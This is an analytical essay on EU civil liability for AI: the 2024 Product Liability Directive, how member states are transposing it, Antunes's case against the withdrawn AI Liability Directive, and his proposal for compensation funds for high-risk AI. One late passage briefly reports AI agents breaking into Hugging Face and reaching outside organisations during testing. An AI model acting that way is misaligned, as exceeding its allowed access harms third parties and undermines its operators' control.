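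The 2024 directive considerably weakens the objection that AI often causes harm without a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a claimant doesn't have to find a faulty line of code. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, manufacturers who design products able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. But a surgical robot that is safer than any surgeon will still injure someone occasionally, and a court may well find that it was as safe as anyone could expect. The patient would then have no claim under the directive.

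Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if any of the following is true:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

A robot that drives into someone on an empty pavement might well meet the last condition. If none of the conditions applies, the court must still presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. Manufacturers may rebut any of these presumptions. Claimants will at first be able to make little use of breaches of the AI Act's high-risk requirements,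 because those requirements do not apply yet.

The 2024 directive also partly matches the authors' position on defences. According to its preamble, a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection can be defective, so the patient in the storm example might have a claim against the robot's manufacturer. If hackers exploit a security weakness that makes a product defective, the manufacturer owes full compensation even if the hackers could be traced. In that respect the directive goes further than the Parliament's 2020 draft. But the manufacturer owes nothing if the security was as good as people were entitled to expect.

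Manufacturers also keep the *development risk defence*, which frees them from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. Fonseca and her co-authors doubted that the 2022 version of this rule would do enough for people injured by AI products already in use. The defence could matter a great deal for systems whose behaviour even experts cannot predict.

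### What it leaves out

The largest gap in the 2024 directive is its treatment of users. A company that runs a delivery robot is not liable under the directive, however much it profits from the robot, unless it counts as a manufacturer. It does so only if it developed the robot for its own use or substantially modified it. Otherwise national law decides whether the company is liable, so the authors' complaint that no single set of rules covers creators and users together remains valid. The directive also only partly solves the problem of alternative causation. Manufacturers who are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, but the claimant must first establish that each of them is liable.

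The 2024 directive also excludes many kinds of loss. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not damage to property used only for work or data used even partly for work. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses are not grounds for a claim by themselves. A borrower refused a loan because of a biased model therefore gets no compensation under the directive, and neither does an investor misled by AI-generated text. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

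Member states could fill some of these gaps, because the 2024 directive preserves national claims based on grounds other than a defect. Portugal, for example, could make hospitals strictly liable for their surgical robots. It would have less freedom with manufacturers, because Article 3 forbids member states to make the rules on defective products stricter or more lenient. The proposed regime's rules for creators would therefore probably need EU legislation.

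### National laws as the deadline arrives

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the 2024 directive into national law. The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 8 December. Products sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which will govern many AI accidents for years. The published text originally read "after 9 December", so products first sold on the 9th would have fallen under neither directive. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the mistake in May.

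Several countries will miss the deadline or barely meet it. By mid-August 2026, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and eight other states had published bills, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, later updated). Portugal was on neither list. The German Bundestag passed its law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the bill's planned start date was 9 December. In Sweden, the parliamentary committee on civil law backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria is further behind, and its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*,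 2026).

Delay matters because people generally cannot rely on a directive itself when they sue a private company. Until national law changes, courts have to apply the old statute and interpret it in line with the 2024 directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

The national laws will also differ. Freeman and colleagues note that Denmark's bill adds liability for distributors who cannot prove they took care. Nine of the states they reviewed, including Germany and Sweden, are keeping the development risk defence, some with exceptions. Finland's bill omits it. If nobody could have discovered a defect in an AI system, its manufacturer might have to compensate an injured person in Finland but not in Sweden.

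## Antunes's own argument: why fault-based rules fail and compensation funds are needed

Henrique Sousa Antunes (2023), in *Non-contractual liability applicable to artificial intelligence*, argues that people injured by high-risk AI systems should be able to claim from a compensation fund, because even strict liability would leave many of them unpaid. Católica's global law school published the text as working paper 2/2023. Antunes wrote it for a University of Trento book, Antoniolli and Iamiceli's *The Making of European Private Law* (2024), where it begins on page 133.

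Antunes had written about AI and civil liability since at least 2019, when he published *Inteligência artificial e responsabilidade civil*. In December 2020, Católica circulated his critique of the European Parliament's October 2020 resolution (*Paper by Prof. Henrique Sousa Antunes*, 2020). Fonseca and her co-authors apparently cite this paper in the liability chapter. The critique later became a chapter in a book on accidents involving autonomous systems, *Civil liability applicable to artificial intelligence* (2023).

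### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

The 2023 paper is mainly an attack on the AI Liability Directive, the Commission's 2022 proposal on fault-based claims. Under the directive, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had been careless. If the claimant proved carelessness or the court presumed it, the court could also presume that the carelessness had caused the system's behaviour. The company could rebut both presumptions.

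The presumption of causality applied only if the link was reasonably likely, so a failure to file a document with an authority would not normally be enough. The claimant still had to prove that the system's output caused the damage. For high-risk systems, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it applied only if the court found that the link would be excessively difficult to prove.

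The Commission postponed deciding on strict liability and compulsory insurance until a review five years after the deadline for national laws. Antunes considers this a retreat, because the Commission had written favourably of strict liability for AI in documents from 2018 and 2020. He also points out that the 2022 proposal for a new Product Liability Directive gave claimants similar help with proof as well as strict liability. In his view, the AI Liability Directive only stopped the gap between claims against operators and claims against producers from growing.

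Antunes suspects that large companies were behind the change. In a consultation that ran from October 2021 to January 2022, 233 respondents answered a question about strict liability for AI. Most groups wanted an EU rule, but most business associations and large companies did not. The Commission said it was balancing the concerns of all the groups, so his suspicion is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. He adds that almost all the small and medium-sized firms supported harmonised strict liability, but there were only nine.

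### The subsidiarity argument

Antunes first argues that the directive breached subsidiarity. He reads Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union as allowing EU action only if it brings a clear benefit. The Commission promised that the directive would bring legal certainty, since companies working across borders would face fewer differences between national laws.

Antunes thinks the directive would not have achieved this for high-risk systems. Its tools help claimants who have to prove fault, but many national laws don't require that proof for dangerous activities. Some presume fault and others impose strict liability. This is the difference that matters for high-risk systems, and the directive would have left it in place. It also allowed countries to keep or adopt rules that favoured claimants more. Antunes accepts that the directive had some use for less dangerous systems, where victims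 need less protection.

Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk AI system to set radiation doses, and an overdose burns a patient. In a country with strict liability for such treatment, the hospital pays even if it checked every dose. But the patient must still prove that the treatment caused the injury, and the directive would not have helped, because its presumption of causality covered only fault-based claims. Antunes thinks this is unfair to the patient. The Commission accepted that AI can make causation very hard to prove, but it offered no extra help with proof where national law already treated the activity as especially dangerous.

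In a country that presumes fault, the hospital avoids liability if it proves it took proper care. The directive would have changed little here either, because the hospital already has to produce the evidence, and Antunes says a presumption of fault typically includes a presumption that the fault could cause such harm. A careful hospital would pay in the first country but not in the second, with or without the directive.

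The argument works for this patient but not for everyone harmed by a high-risk system. The AI Act's high-risk category also covers software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, which few people would call a dangerous activity under national liability law. A rejected applicant would usually have to prove fault, and the directive would have made that easier. Even in the country that presumes fault, the patient might have used disclosed records to dispute the hospital's account of its own care. Antunes notes that Italian law has been turning its rule on dangerous activities, Article 2050 of the Civil Code, into a form of strict liability. If other countries do the same, the differences he describes will shrink without EU action.

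It is also hard to argue from subsidiarity to a stronger law, because the principle is about whether the EU or its member states should act. If the directive had no clear benefit, the natural conclusion is that the EU should have left the matter to them. Antunes believes the EU should act because it can give companies and victims the same rules everywhere. But that is a separate premise, and it does not settle whether the common rule should be strict liability, a fund or something weaker.

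Members of the European Parliament also disagreed about whether the directive added value. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of it in Parliament, defended it as a way to combine 27 national liability laws, but said he would consider dropping it if it created no added value (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). In May 2025, the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked for its rejection (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

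### Innovation before the accident, precaution after it

Antunes's second argument is about two principles of EU policy. One is the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a danger that science has not yet established if a preliminary assessment gives reasonable grounds for concern. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made this principle part of EU environmental law, and it has since spread to other areas.

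The innovation principle comes from business. In October 2013, the heads of twelve multinational companies wrote to the presidents of the main EU institutions to complain that regulators were becoming too afraid of risk. They wanted lawmakers to take full account of the effect on innovation whenever they considered a precautionary law. The Commission later took up the principle and said in 2018 that it would apply to new AI rules.

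Antunes thinks the 2021 proposal for the AI Act put innovation first. Article 9 required providers of high-risk systems to manage known and foreseeable risks, but not dangers that scientists only suspected. Providers could also sell a system if its remaining risk was "acceptable", a term the proposal did not define. The adopted Act takes the same approach.

Antunes would accept lawmakers allowing a system on the market despite some doubt about its safety, if they made sure that anyone it injured was compensated. Fault-based liability does not ensure this, because a company that followed the safety rules can often show that it was careful. As a result, people injured by risks that lawmakers had decided to accept are the victims most likely to get nothing.

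Antunes cites product liability as evidence that the EU can do better. In the 1985 directive, lawmakers described strict liability as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. In 1999 they added that the directive balanced consumer protection with innovation. But in 2022 the Commission refused even a general presumption of fault for AI, because it thought higher liability risks might hamper innovation. Antunes also objects that a victim would have a better claim against the producer than against the operator for the same accident.

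These quotations show what lawmakers intended, but they are not evidence of how strict liability affected investment. The 1985 directive was also not fully strict, because it let member states keep the development risk defence. Antunes would interpret that defence narrowly, so that a producer could not use it if even a minority of scientists had given well-founded warnings.

"Precaution" is also an odd word for paying people after an accident, since the principle is meant to prevent harm. Antunes is aware of this and doesn't want to use liability to prevent harm. He argues only that precaution can justify relaxing the usual requirements of fault and causation. His case seems to depend more on fairness than on precaution. If society accepts a risk for its benefits, the few people who get hurt should not bear the losses alone.

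Luisa Antoniolli, who wrote the concluding remarks to the Trento book, agrees with much of the criticism. She writes that the complexity of AI could make fault almost impossible to prove, and that the directive's tools would not have fully protected victims. But she does not endorse funds, and writes that the choice between liability, compulsory insurance and social insurance depends on political, social and economic priorities.

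### Why strict liability is not enough

The argument so far supports strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, which the Parliament had already proposed in 2020. Antunes then argues that strict liability would not be enough. A victim must still find the person who controlled the risk, and that person may have a defence. Finding that person is harder with an opaque system, where bad data, a security breach and a fault in a connected device may all have contributed to one injury. Lawsuits would be slow and expensive, and many would fail.

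Antunes therefore proposes compensation funds for damage caused by high-risk systems. An injured person could claim without showing that anyone was liable, the same condition Fonseca and her co-authors set for a useful fund. European public money would cover at least part of the cost, and the fund could recover money from whoever was liable. Ordinary liability law would still apply to all other AI systems.

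The patient with radiation burns could then claim from a fund in either country, and whether the hospital had been careful would matter only if the fund later tried to recover the money. But someone would still have to decide whether the overdose caused the injury, which may be difficult with a patient who was already seriously ill. Antunes does not explain what a claimant would have to prove, how much the fund would pay or who would decide claims.

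When harm has several possible causes, the law could instead hold a single operator strictly liable, as Andrea Bertolini (2025) recommends for high-risk systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament. The victim would know whom to sue, and no public money would be needed. This answers much of Antunes's third argument, if the operator is insured or can afford to pay.

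The Portuguese lawyer André Torres (2024), in *Análise da Resolução do Parlamento Europeu, de 20 de Outubro de 2020*, also prefers the Parliament's approach to the Commission's. He describes the Parliament's as strict liability supported by insurance and a guarantee fund. Such funds usually pay when nobody else can, but Antunes would let victims of high-risk systems go to the fund first.

### The analogy with compensation for sacrifice

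Antunes justifies the use of public money with a Portuguese rule called compensation for sacrifice. Under Article 16 of Law 67/2007, the state must compensate people if, for reasons of public interest, it imposes burdens on them or causes them "special and abnormal damage", even if it has done nothing wrong. In a 2012 case, the authorities had slaughtered birds to protect public health. The court held that the damage was special because all consumers benefited but only the owners lost their birds.

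Antunes sees a parallel with high-risk AI. Lawmakers tolerate some danger so that Europe can compete in the technology, and a few people get hurt for the benefit of everyone else. He argues that the public should help compensate them because their sacrifice serves the public.

Antunes himself raises the main objection, which is that damage is special only if it puts particular people in a worse position than most others, and almost anyone could be injured by AI. He replies with questions suggesting that consumers' interests are sacrificed to the freedom of business and science, and that users of high-risk systems face more danger than other people. The second point is stronger, but it does not cover everybody, since a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot may never have used one.

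A court could instead ask who was actually injured, which would make the pedestrian's damage special. But almost every accident victim's damage would then be special too, so the condition would exclude little.

The analogy is also weak because in the bird case the state itself destroyed the property, whereas a private company usually operates an AI system and profits from it. Governments also allow cars on the road knowing that some people will die, and they usually make motorists buy insurance rather than pay every victim out of taxes. Article 16 binds only Portuguese public bodies, so Antunes can borrow the idea behind it, but an EU fund would need its own legal basis.

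### Deterrence and the cost to taxpayers

If a fund pays for accidents, operators may have less reason to prevent them. Antunes replies that liability would keep its preventive effect, because the fund could recover money from those responsible. How well this works depends on what makes someone responsible. He suggests that harmonised rules for the fund's recovery claims could require a breach of due diligence, but leaves the details for separate work.

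Suppose a hospital group could prevent injuries costing €1 million a year by spending €400,000 on an extra check that due diligence does not require. Under strict liability, the group would save €600,000 by introducing the check. If the fund can recover only from careless operators, the group saves nothing and may not introduce it. Charging higher contributions to operators with more accidents would restore some of the incentive, much as insurance premiums do. Antunes says in a footnote that contributions from operators seem justified, but he does not say how to calculate them.

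The fund would also face the problems of proof that led him to propose it. It would have more money and expertise than a patient and would learn from earlier claims, but if the causes of AI accidents are as hard to establish as he says, it will often be unable to show who was responsible. The harder that is to prove, the less the fund is likely to recover, and the more taxpayers and contributing operators would have to pay.

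### Where high-risk begins

Under this proposal, the definition of a high-risk AI system determines whether a victim could go to the fund or would need a liability claim. Antunes describes high-risk systems as those most dangerous to fundamental rights, and he relies on the AI Act's category. Bertolini's study does the same, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

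That category was designed to identify systems that need special safeguards, not the victims who most need compensation. A system outside the category can cause a serious injury. The category also includes systems whose typical victims lose a job or a loan, and Antunes does not say how a fund would value such losses.

General-purpose AI makes the problem more urgent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). The European Commission has been looking into incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents reached outside organisations during testing (Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). A general-purpose agent is not automatically a high-risk system under the AI Act, so a fund limited to high-risk systems might pay the victims nothing.

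A September 2024 study by the European Parliament's research service recommended extending the AI Liability Directive to general-purpose and other "high-impact" systems, according to the Parliament's file history. The study also suggested replacing the directive with a regulation on liability for software in general. A fund with a similarly broad scope would exclude fewer victims but cost considerably more.

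### The withdrawal of the directive

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach (*Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025*, 2025). It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025).

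The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have influenced the decision, but the directive's prospects were already poor, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Social Democrat MEP Tiemo Wölken sued the Commission for documents about the withdrawal (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025). The Parliament's legal affairs committee later rejected a proposal to sue the Commission over the withdrawal itself (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

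Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, gave the further reason that member states would have applied the directive "in different ways", according to Kroet. Antunes's first argument is similar, but he wanted a stronger measure, whereas the Commission dropped the directive. Bertolini's study took a position between the two. It judged the original draft worse than no legislation, but recommended adding strict liability for high-risk systems (MLex, *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study*, 2025).

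The Parliament debated the subject again on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules, Stanciuc reports.

Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the reluctance of national governments and pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an earlier interview that the Act's fines can punish companies without compensating anyone. The critics mainly wanted new liability rules, which would still fall short of the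 fund Antunes wants.
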